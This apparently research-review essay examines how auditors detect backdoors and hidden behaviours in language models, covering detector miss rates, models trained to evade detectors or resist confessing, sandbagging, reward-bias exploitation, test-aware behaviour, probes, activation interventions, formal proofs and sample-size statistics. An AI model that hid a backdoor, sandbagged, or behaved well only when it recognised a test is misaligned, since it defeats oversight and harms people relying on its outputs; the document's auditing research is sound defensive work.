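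Some of the undetected backdoors barely worked. The strongest backdoor for negative sentiment worked on only 5% of triggered prompts in a model with 7 billion parameters and 8% in one with 70 billion. Failing to find such a weak trigger is closer to Llama's null result on the Hemisphere task than to a miss. The count of 14 out of 28 is therefore neither a reliable detection rate nor a reliable lower limit for one, because it includes these weak backdoors and the search had a head start that no auditor would have.

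Auditors also have a head start when they can access the model's original version. Companies often adapt a public model by training it further, and an auditor can then look for what this training changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods that look for differences in the weights, activations on ordinary text, or output probabilities. Each method produces a ranked list of words that should describe what is new about the model. If a backdoor makes the model bring up whales, for example, "whale" should be near the top.

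The researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters and trained variants to evade particular methods. The table gives the rank of the first whale-related word in a list of 72,558, based on the most advanced version of the weight and activation comparisons.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave less trace on ordinary text | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
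| Weights rearranged | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Change confined to some of the weights | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Every method found the ordinary backdoor, but none found every variant. An auditor who used only the output comparison would have detected the first version easily but learned nothing from the second, even though the triggered behaviour remained. These methods miss different cases, unlike the activation-based detectors in the Alice and Bob experiments, so combining them should make it less likely that they all miss the same one. The test may exaggerate how well the second version hides, because the researchers trained it to suppress the same words they then looked for. Other words related to whales might still have revealed it.

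An auditor would also notice less than the ranks suggest. Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that their score is for comparing methods and is not a detector, because it requires knowing which word to look for. In the list where "whale" came first, the next words were "the", "for" and "s". An auditor who didn't know about the whale backdoor would have to guess which of these mattered.

### Detections that disappear with a control

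To count misses correctly, researchers also have to check that the detections are real. If a detector reacts to something other than the planted behaviour and this is counted as a detection, its measured detection rate will be too high. A result with no detections will then look like stronger evidence than it is.

Petrowitsch and colleagues checked for this with matched controls. For every backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The control was therefore trained on the trigger equally often but had no backdoor. The check went well for the whale backdoor, as no method ranked whale words highly in the control.

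Two other apparent successes turned out not to be detections. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a particular rare word. In a version trained with a lighter method, which restricts how the weights can change, the best weight comparison ranked words connected with refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal", at the very top. But these words ranked just as high for the control. The method had picked up the effect of training on refusals, which was present in both models.

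The second case was a new method for finding the trigger instead of the behaviour. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, one of them in two versions, but it also ranked the trigger highly in the controls. Any training on prompts that contain the word will teach the model to detect it, whether or not the word triggers a behaviour. A high rank therefore isn't evidence of a backdoor, though the method can still supply candidates for an auditor to test.

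Modular addition served as an accidental control in the Alice and Bob experiments. Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule on this task, yet the average detector separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.878. If the model hardly switched between rules, the detectors can't have been responding to a switch. They may have been responding to the names, despite the researchers' efforts to prevent this. If so, some of the high scores on the other arithmetic tasks may also be partly due to the names, and the true detection rate for faulty rules would be lower than the table indicates.

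The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence against a backdoor if the detector often flags clean models too. Suppose a detector flags 16 of 20 backdoored models and almost no untouched ones. An auditor might calculate that the absence of an alarm divides the odds of a backdoor by about five. But suppose the detector also flags 12 of 20 matched controls, which are models without the backdoor that had the same kind of training as the suspect. It then raises no alarm for 20% of backdoored models and 40% of controls, so the absence of an alarm only halves the odds. The false alarm rate has little effect on this calculation when it is low, but it may not be low for models trained like the suspect.

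Controls require knowledge that auditors often lack. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors shifted a model's score on a standard test of truthfulness by up to 10 percentage points, and they recommend watching for such shifts. But they measured them against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls don't include a model whose owner trained it to talk about whales for an innocent reason, and such a model would probably produce the same list of words as the backdoored one.

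### How well do planted patterns stand in for natural ones?

All these miss rates are for patterns that someone planted, but auditors most fear patterns that nobody put there on purpose. Planted patterns differ from natural ones in several ways, some of which make them easier to detect and others harder.

Some test setups make planted patterns easier to find. Researchers usually plant a pattern through brief training on little else. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, the backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. They note that in a realistic attack it might be a small fraction of a large, legitimate dataset, so the strongest changes in the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate part. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise point to evidence that narrow training alters a small and readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged gradually over the whole of training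 could be spread more widely.

Researchers also tend to measure detection on the patterns that took hold best. Johnston and colleagues tried to exclude models that had failed to learn the Bob behaviour, and Keenan and colleagues scored only the prompts on which the backdoor fired. Both rules are reasonable, since a detector can't miss a pattern that isn't there, but they favour strong patterns, which are easier to detect. After 1,024 examples of the tag, Keenan and colleagues' smaller model gave the hostile answer to 74% of triggered prompts, and the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.779. After 4,096 examples, the figures were 98% and 0.943. A natural pattern that affects one answer in ten could do real harm while being much weaker than the patterns behind the best published results.

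The triggers are often simpler than those that worry people. Hughes and colleagues say that the backdoors in their own collection aren't the most concerning kind. They think the most dangerous triggers depend on the model's awareness of its situation, such as whether it is being tested. No list of candidate strings would contain a trigger like that. But a trigger based on meaning can be easier to hit than a fixed phrase. One of their models learned to stop refusing requests when the prompt contained a phrase referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time. An auditor could have found this backdoor without guessing the intended name. If natural patterns are similarly broad, ordinary testing may expose more of them than experiments with exact phrases suggest.

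Other differences make planted patterns harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, and Keenan and colleagues trained one to hide from detectors. A flaw that arises by accident has no such protection. Taylor and Bloom argue that the sandbagging models in AISI's game may have been unrealistically hard to detect because the red team trained them directly to underperform. A model that sandbagged without such training would probably have to work out when and how to do so, and might do some of this in text that an auditor can read. The red team's models had learned to imitate a weaker model closely, perhaps without representing this as deception, so questioning them revealed little and the probes may have had less to detect.

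Taylor and Bloom also see reasons for the opposite view. Direct training may create unusually strong internal signals that probes can easily pick up, and a model sandbagging for its own reasons might resist the training that restored the planted models' performance. Their experience shows that detection can depend heavily on why a model underperforms. In a trial game, the blue team easily caught an earlier sandbagger that had learned from an instruction to underperform, because its mistakes were obviously deliberate. The models in the main game underperformed in much the same way for a different reason, and one of them passed as the safest of the five.

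With natural patterns, it may be unclear what counts as a miss. Many ordinary models do better with a different prompt or a little more training, and nobody would call that sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom concede that their password-locked models also did worse in some circumstances than in others. The red team's records determined which models counted as sandbagging. No such records exist for a model from ordinary training, so two careful auditors could agree on everything it does and still disagree about whether it has the pattern.

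Johnston and colleagues call their changes to the models "quite artificial" and warn that detection could fall to chance on real tasks. Experiments with planted patterns are still useful, but an auditor usually learns more from a miss than from a catch. If a detector misses a strong, simple pattern that nobody has disguised, as happened with Llama on Sentiment, there is little reason to trust it when it finds no subtler ones. If it catches such a pattern, then finding nothing in another model is evidence against similar patterns there. The auditor must still judge how likely a natural pattern is to resemble the planted one. In the earlier calculation, this judgement was *b*, the chance that the pattern lies in a blind spot. Planting a wider variety of patterns gives an auditor better grounds for estimating *b*. Even changing how researchers plant the same 14 behaviours moves the success rate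 in AuditBench from 51% to 22%.

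## What evidence can support a claim of robustness?

Suppose a city council uses a language model to score builders' bids from 0 to 100, and a losing bidder suspects that the model favours a company called Caldermoor. The council wants to claim that the model is robust to the name, meaning that adding the name to a bid changes the score by less than one point on average across the kinds of contract the council awards. Six kinds of evidence could support this claim, ranging in strength from a detector with a known miss rate finding no anomalies to a mathematical proof, which researchers generally consider out of reach for large language models.

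### A detector with a known miss rate

To find out what a detector would miss, the auditor trains copies of the model to favour other companies, and trains controls on neutral text about the same companies. If the detector catches 36 of the 40 biased copies and flags almost none of the controls, a negative result on the council's model cuts the odds of a similar bias to about a tenth of what they were. This is useful evidence against such a bias, provided that an unplanted bias would affect the activations in much the same way as the planted ones.

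That condition can easily fail. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a public model that they assume to be clean to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the public model doesn't learn it, and the auditor can look for prompts on which the two models' activations still differ. On eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored about 7 or more standard deviations above ordinary prompts, well above the 1.645 needed to be in the top 5%. On a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, prompts about politically sensitive topics in China scored only 0.85. The researchers hadn't planted any censorship in that model, so the low score could mean either that the method missed something or that there was little to find.

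A bias towards Caldermoor might resemble censorship more than a backdoor, since the model could have learned it from ordinary text. The auditor should therefore plant some biases by mixing favourable articles into a large training set, instead of only training the copies on biased scores.

Someone who plants a bias deliberately can also train the model to evade the detector. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive love of Harry Potter. In one version, prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 31st among 518 groups of prompts, just outside the top 5%, and the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggering prompts. They concluded that evading the detector sacrifices the backdoor, but favouritism that works about half the time would still be worth a lot to Caldermoor.

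### Changing only the name

An auditor who knows which name to suspect can test its effect without a detector. The auditor takes several hundred real bids, makes two versions of each that differ only in the bidder's name, and compares the scores. Because price, schedule and design are the same in both versions, a consistent difference in score must come from the name. Unlike an anomaly score, this difference measures the effect that the council's claim is about.

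The comparison should include many other names, because swapping any name for another may move the score a little. The auditor should report how often the score moves as well as the average change. If the name Caldermoor added 20 points to a tenth of the bids and took 20 points from another tenth, the average change would be zero, but a fifth of the bids would have badly distorted scores.

The result holds only for the conditions in the test. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give a set reply only when a prompt relates to both fruit and snow sports. A paired test that added fruit to prompts about other subjects would miss this backdoor. Similarly, the council's model might favour Caldermoor only on contracts above £10 million, or react to its managing director's name instead of the company's. The auditor can vary the contracts and test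 more names, but has to think of these possibilities first.

A difference in scores doesn't prove that the difference is improper. If the training data included a report that Caldermoor's last bridge collapsed, the name would carry information about the bid. The model still wouldn't be robust to the name, but the council might want it to use that information.

### Searching for the trigger

If the losing bidder suspects favouritism but can't say which company benefits, the auditor knows only the behaviour to look for, an undeserved score, and has to search for the input that triggers it. Finding a single name that reliably adds ten points is enough to refute the claim of robustness. A failed search is another null result, and its value depends on how often the same search finds triggers that are known to be there.

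Trying names from a list works only if the list includes the right one. The search by andrq and colleagues worked backwards from the behaviour:

1. They looked for a change to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that made the model give the suspicious reply to ordinary prompts.
2. They compared this change with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which have readable labels.
3. They wrote prompts based on those labels and checked whether the prompts produced the reply.

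Their best method recovered the triggers of all three models in which they had planted a simple backdoor. In one case, the searcher worked out from the reply alone that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

The method failed in two more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. The search found changes to the activations that made the model warn people about bananas, but no feature related to peanuts. The other test used the ordinary Llama model and started from the reply "Phobos and Deimos", the names of Mars's moons, to look for features related to Mars. The best method found none, and a simpler one found only one, at one of the three layers tested, along with nine unrelated features.

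The simple backdoors may have been unusually easy to find. Each produced a fixed reply that contained clues to its trigger, although the search for the fruit trigger still worked after the researchers cut the reply down to "I won't answer". An auditor who measured the search's power on these backdoors would have counted three successes out of three and badly overestimated its power to find the link between peanuts and bananas. For the council's model, a fairer measurement would be to plant favouritism for randomly chosen companies in several ways and ask a colleague who doesn't know which companies were chosen to find them.

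### Can a probe show that the model uses the name?

An auditor with access to the activations might train a probe to tell Caldermoor's bids from other companies' bids. Even 99% accuracy would be hardly any evidence of favouritism, because the company's name is in the text. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the complete input constrains a deterministic model's activations, so finding information from the input there is unsurprising. A perfectly fair model also has to process the name to repeat it in its report.

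The probe may be responding to the writing style of Caldermoor's bids rather than to the name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe can respond to something merely correlated with its target. Later layers may also never use the information that the probe reads. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe read a concept with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, but changing the activations had by far the clearest effect at one early layer.

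To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to change its activations and observe the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares this kind of test with probes on an image model that counts black shapes. The model has a separate list of activations for each patch of the image, and one more list that it uses to produce the answer. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the total count from these lists. They also used a technique called activation patching, in which they ran the model on an image with two shapes and an image with one, then copied the activations for a single patch from the first run into the second.

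In the middle layers, the probes read the count poorly from patches that contained a shape, yet copying such a patch's activations could change the model's answer from one to two. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on these patches, but copying their activations no longer changed the answer. There was a similar mismatch in the list used for the answer, where the probes could read the count by the middle layers but copying the list had an effect only in the final ones. The experiment shows that such mismatches can occur in both directions, but it covered only one model and 20 pairs of images, too few to establish how common they are.

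An auditor who can't read the bidder's name from the activations can't conclude that the model ignores it, because the probe may be at the wrong layer or too simple. For example, suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, and they are equal exactly when the bidder is Caldermoor. Neither activation is informative alone. A linear probe, which can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold, classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly. The next layers of the network aren't limited to weighted sums and can determine whether the bidder is Caldermoor in all four cases.

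### Changing the activations

To test whether the council's model uses the name, the auditor can average the activations on bids that name Caldermoor and subtract the average for the same bids with other names. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that roughly represents the name. The auditor then adds this direction to the activations on other companies' bids and removes it from those on Caldermoor's. If *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, then removing it from activations *a* gives:

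a′ = a − (a · v)v

If the other companies' scores rise and Caldermoor's fall, the scores depend on this direction. If the scores don't change, that is evidence that they don't depend on it, at least for bids like those tested. This test can cover more cases than swapping names in the text, because the company's nickname or best-known building may activate the same representation.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers taught a model that the system grading its answers had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and trained it to exploit them. When the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, some of its active features concerned the grader's biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add chocolate, which they couldn't have shown just by seeing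 that the features were active.

A probe is a poor guide to which features to change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer falsely and studied a probe that reads from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They ranked the model's features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. On held-out statements, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The features that ranked high only for the probe therefore had some influence on the answer, but much less than their weight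 in the probe would suggest.

If removing the direction for Caldermoor leaves the scores unchanged, the auditor still has to check that the removal worked. The model may represent the name in several directions or at several layers, so it could still use a copy the auditor missed. One check is to ask the model who submitted the bid. If it still answers correctly, the removal was incomplete. If the auditor removes too much, the scores may change for reasons unrelated to Caldermoor.

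Adding a direction can also mislead. In the banana experiment, andrq and colleagues found changes to the activations that had no recognisable link to peanuts but still produced the warning. A large enough change may produce favouritism in a model that would never show it on real text. The auditor should therefore keep the change about as large as the one the name itself causes, check that the model still produces sensible reports, and compare the effect with that of random directions.

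### When do two methods count as two pieces of evidence?

Suppose two methods each miss 20 of 100 planted biases. If their misses are independent, about 4 biases escape both methods, and finding nothing with either method lowers the odds of a similar bias by a factor of about 25. If they miss 18 of the same biases, the odds fall by a factor of less than 6, hardly more than with one method. Both figures assume that the methods rarely raise false alarms. The auditor can measure this overlap by running both methods on the same planted biases and counting how many they both miss.

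An audit method that does worse overall can still be worth adding to a better one. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of earlier conversations, which lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%, below its rate with conversation alone. But with the summaries, the agent identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, while its successes on excessive concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. If the misses were independent, an auditor who ran both kinds of audit would miss the deferential habit about 26% of the time, compared with 36% for one who ran only the audit with summaries. The misses probably aren't fully independent, because the 64 audits covered only four models with this habit, and some may have been hard for both methods.

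Methods that look different can also respond to the same thing. In Anthropic's experiment, the most successful team prompted the model with a phrase about an AI having "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and used them to find the training documents that described the grader's biases. This seemed to extract hidden knowledge from the model. The researchers later found that searching the training data for the same phrase worked equally well, probably because the documents used similar wording. Agreement between the two methods was therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared. When the query was a chocolate omelette recipe, however, the ordinary search returned only more recipes, while the features still led to the biases.

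For Caldermoor, the auditor could combine a paired test, an intervention on the activations, and a search of the training data for text that praises the company. The paired test and the intervention may both miss a bias if they use the same bids, for example if the model favours Caldermoor only on contracts above £10 million and all the test bids are smaller. The training data may be particularly useful because searching it doesn't depend on which bids the auditor tests. In Anthropic's experiment, the three teams with access to the training data found the hidden objective and the one team without it did not, although four teams are too few to show how much the access helped.

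### Is behaviour enough?

Researchers disagree about whether tests of behaviour can support claims of safety without evidence from inside the model. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that such tests can't single out one explanation for their results if the model can respond to signs that it is being tested. Suppose the council's model scores fairly whenever a bid looks like part of a test, and favours Caldermoor otherwise. On the test, it behaves exactly like a fair model, so no analysis of the results can tell the two apart. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when a prompt stated that it was part of an evaluation, and less reliably when the prompt only implied it.

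The theorem rules out certainty, but Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests of behaviour remain informative. How much doubt they leave depends on how likely it was, before testing, that the model would respond to signs of a test. If a bias disappears whenever the model recognises a test, repeating such tests won't expose it.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider behavioural evidence sufficient to support claims about limits on bias and specified kinds of robustness, but not to show that a model has no hidden objective. By this standard, a paired test could support the claim that Caldermoor's name changes scores by less than a point, but it couldn't show that the model has no aim of helping the company.

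This distinction is useful but not quite enough, because if the model can recognise the test, even the modest claim about scores fails for real bids. The auditor can reduce this risk by running the paired test on bids as they arrive, in exactly the format the council uses. Each bid goes through the model once with its real name and once with another. If the copies differ from real bids only in the name, the model has little else by which to recognise the test.

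Evidence from inside the model also isn't enough without evidence from its behaviour. The council's claim is about points on a score, and a direction in the activations doesn't show how many points the name changes it by. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap on its own. In AuditBench, tools that read or change activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from examples. The best tools used only the model's text.

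Seth and Sankarapu propose adding probes and similar methods to the tests that outside evaluators run when developers voluntarily give them pre-release access to a model. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false alarm rate of 1%. A probe can detect a behaviour well without measuring its cause, as long as what it measures reliably accompanies the behaviour. To support a claim of robustness, an auditor also has to show that this connection holds across the range of inputs the claim covers.

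### What can anyone prove?

A formal guarantee covers every input in a defined set, including those that nobody tested. One way to obtain it is randomized smoothing. As *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how this works for image classifiers. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each pixel of each copy, and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies give that answer, with *p* above one half, then the answer can't change as long as the image changes by less than a distance of

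R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is about 1.16. Suppose the council's model reads scanned bids, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Adding a solid black logo of 20 by 20 pixels to a white page moves the image by √400, or 20, which is far outside the radius. The guarantee covers faint changes spread over the page, but not Caldermoor's logo.

The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, not to the model's answer on a single copy. Estimating *p* takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), and sampling leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling by using networks whose output can change only a limited amount for a given change in the input. It extends such certificates to image models with a billion parameters.

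Words can't be changed slightly by adding noise, as images can. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that sentences have no natural equivalent of the small region around an image, and proves its guarantees only for the final stage of a text classifier. *CluCERT* (2025) describes other methods that hide random words instead. Suppose the council's model judges many copies of a bid, each with a random 80% of the words hidden, and recommends the bid if most copies pass. If the name Caldermoor occurs once, it is visible in only 20% of copies, so replacing it can change the result for at most 20% of them. A bid that passes in 75% of copies would still pass in at least 55% with another name.

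This argument works whether or not the model has learned to favour Caldermoor. But if the name occurs five times, it appears at least once in about 67% of copies, and the guarantee no longer holds. The model also has to judge a building project from a fifth of the text.

The other approach is to prove something about the network itself. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers with a single layer to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower limits on the models' accuracy in several ways, including these:

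| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Try every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the model's components separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely more on an explanation of how the components work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs use an explanation of how the model works to avoid trying every input. They must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, and these worst cases accumulate from one component to the next. In a network with dozens of layers, the proven accuracy could easily fall to zero. A proven minimum for average accuracy also doesn't rule out a trigger. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so an accuracy of 99.92% leaves room for about 13,000 wrong answers, which could all share a pattern.

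Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved a property closer to the one the council wants, namely that changing details irrelevant to the task doesn't change the answer. The model, about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2, had to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof covers a circuit with three connections and a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and the property failed on a prompt outside that list. Somani had to remove some of the network's operations and replace parts of it with short programs to make the proof possible, so it doesn't apply to the original model.

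Even small image transformers are still hard to verify. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) tested models that recognise handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.03. For models that only distinguish 0 from 1, their method raised the share of correctly classified images that had a guarantee from 20.3% to 77.8%. For models that recognise all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that proofs about circuits inside transformers still work only on small models. *BEAVER* (2025) says that researchers generally consider rigorous verification of large language models infeasible because of their size.

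The council can get a guarantee for a finite list without any of these techniques. If the model always gives the same score to the same text, running it on 500 bids with 100 names each proves what it does on those 50,000 inputs only. The council could also have a simple program replace every bidder's name with "the bidder" before the text reaches the model. Two bids that differ only in the name then become identical, so they get the same score whatever the model has learned. This guarantee covers every name that the program removes, but the model may still recognise Caldermoor by its address or its list of earlier projects.

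## How many tests does a claim of robustness need?

Most claims of robustness cover inputs that nobody has written yet, so the auditor has to test a random sample and calculate how often the model could still fail on the rest. Even if the model never fails in the test, that figure isn't zero.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that a bank's model receives, inserts the suspicious phrase into each, and reads the replies. None of them discloses account details. If the model fails on a share *p* of such prompts and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

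(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln(0.05) is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 5%.

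If one of the 3,000 replies discloses account details, the bound rises to about 0.16%. Training the model to handle that prompt and rerunning the same test doesn't bring the bound back to 0.1%. The developer has now fitted the model to the test, so the auditor needs 3,000 new prompts.

The bound is also an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the auditor runs a separate test of 3,000 prompts for each of ten kinds of failure, finds none, and adds up the ten bounds to get 1%. That total probably greatly overstates the risk. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate for each kind is now 1 in 3,002, about a third of the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in further calculations like this one, and recommends a prior that reflects what people already know.

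A clean test can rule out a high failure rate but barely help distinguish between two low ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result on 520 prompts changes the odds between two possible rates of harmful output. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies those odds by 0.77, because a clean result is likely at either rate. Dividing the odds by 20 in the second case would take about 6,000 clean prompts, twice as many as the rule of three requires to exclude a rate of 0.1%.

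Kaur correctly adds that at higher harm rates a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, but this is easy to misread. A model that fails on 1% of prompts should fail about five times in 520, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would.

### What if the detector misses failures?

So far, the auditor has recognised every failure. If the auditor relies on a detector that flags only a share *d* of failing prompts, each test reveals a failure with probability *p* × *d*. A clean result puts a bound of 3/*n* on this product, so the bound on the failure rate itself is

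p ≤ 3 / (n × d)

At a detection rate of 8%, the 3,000 tests bound the failure rate only at 1.25%. To get back to 0.1%, the auditor would need 37,500 tests. (Here *d* is the share of failing prompts that the detector flags, not the share of backdoored models that an audit catches.)

The auditor also has to estimate *d*. If the 8% comes from catching 8 of 100 planted cases, the true rate could be as low as about 4%, which would raise the bound to 2.5%. A detector that flags 1% of normal prompts will also raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 tests, so the auditor can report "no failures" only if someone has checked those alarms and found nothing wrong.

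Vets deal with the same difficulties when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. They can't test every animal, and the test misses some infected ones. So they state a minimum prevalence, the smallest share of animals that would be infected if the disease were present at all. Then they test enough animals to be 95% sure of finding at least one case at that prevalence. Cameron and Baldock published a formula for this in 1998 that allows for missed infections, false alarms and the size of the herd. If the population is large and vets can recheck any positive result, the chance of finding at least one case at prevalence *P* is

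1 − (1 − P × d)ⁿ

With a minimum prevalence of 2% and a test that detects 80% of infected animals, vets need to test only 186 animals. If all of them test negative, the vets can declare the population free of the disease, meaning that any infection probably affects fewer than 2% of animals.

An auditor can use the same formula but needs a different reason for choosing the minimum prevalence. Vets have some reason to think that a contagious disease wouldn't stay in one animal out of a million. A backdoor doesn't spread from one prompt to another, and a model can have one that affects a single phrase. The minimum for a model therefore has to be based on how much harm people will tolerate. If the bank's model handles a million letters a day that contain the phrase, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 disclosures a day.

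### When are two failure rates close enough?

Many models sometimes fail even without the pattern. For these models, a claim of robustness is about how much the pattern changes the failure rate. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2.0% of prompts without the pattern and 2.4% of prompts with it. The auditor wants to show that the pattern changes the rate by less than one percentage point.

The usual method is an equivalence test, which reverses the ordinary null hypothesis by assuming a difference at least as large as the margin. Donald Schuirmann described the standard version in 1987 for comparing drug formulations. It uses two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the pattern raises the rate by at least the margin, and the second tests the hypothesis that it lowers the rate by at least that much. An auditor who rejects both at the 5% level can conclude that the difference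 is within the margin. An auditor who cares only about increases needs only the first test.

A simpler way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end. The true difference can't lie beyond both ends at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still about 5%.

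With *n* prompts in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.020 × 0.980 + 0.024 × 0.976)/n]

For 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.66 percentage points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed difference of 0.4 points. The table shows what happens if the auditor observes the same two rates in larger samples.

| Prompts in each group | 90% interval, in percentage points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within one point? |
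|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.7 to 1.5 | No | No |
| 5,000 | −0.1 to 0.9 | No | Yes |
| 50,000 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 prompts in each group, the auditor can't tell whether the pattern matters. The difference would not be significant on an ordinary test with either 1,000 or 5,000 prompts per group, though only the larger of these samples supports a claim of robustness. With 50,000, the pattern clearly has an effect, but the model is still robust to it by the stated standard.

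Even 5,000 prompts leave a good deal to luck. If the true difference is 0.4 points, a test of that size will show equivalence only about two times in three. Using the same prompts with and without the pattern can help a lot. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, 18 get a harmful answer both ways, 6 only with the pattern and 2 only without it. The rates are again 2.4% and 2.0%, but the interval is now about −0.1 to 0.9, as narrow as with 5,000 unmatched prompts in each group. (It depends on just eight prompts, so an auditor should check it with an exact method.)

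The result also depends on the margin. With a margin of half a point, 5,000 prompts in each group would no longer show equivalence. An auditor who has already seen the interval could pick a margin of 0.9 points and report equivalence. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, who has promoted equivalence tests in his field, advises researchers to set the margin at the smallest effect that would matter to them before collecting data.

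For a model, I think the people who would be harmed, or a regulator acting for them, should choose the margin, because the developer benefits from a wide one. A margin of one percentage point is looser than it sounds, because it would let the pattern raise the rate of harmful answers from 2% to almost 3%, an increase of nearly half. A margin of 0.1 points would require about 100 times as many prompts.

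### Prompts that aren't an independent random sample

These formulas assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive. Suppose 5% of the letters to the bank are in Welsh and the auditor tested only English ones. The clean result bounds the failure rate for English letters at 0.1%, but the model could fail on every Welsh one. The bound for all letters is therefore about 5.1%, and testing more English letters would hardly lower it.

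Small changes in wording can matter as much as a change of language. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in eight million, but for one of the question's 25 rewordings it was 28%. An auditor who tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk when people ask in their own words.

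The tests must also be independent. Researchers often produce thousands of prompts by filling in templates, and variants of one template tend to pass or fail together. If the 3,000 prompts come from 60 templates with 50 variants each, and variants of the same template always give the same result, the auditor has in effect run 60 tests, and the bound is about 5%. If the correlation between variants is only 0.1, a common correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. The 3,000 prompts then count as about 508 independent tests, and the bound is roughly 0.6%.

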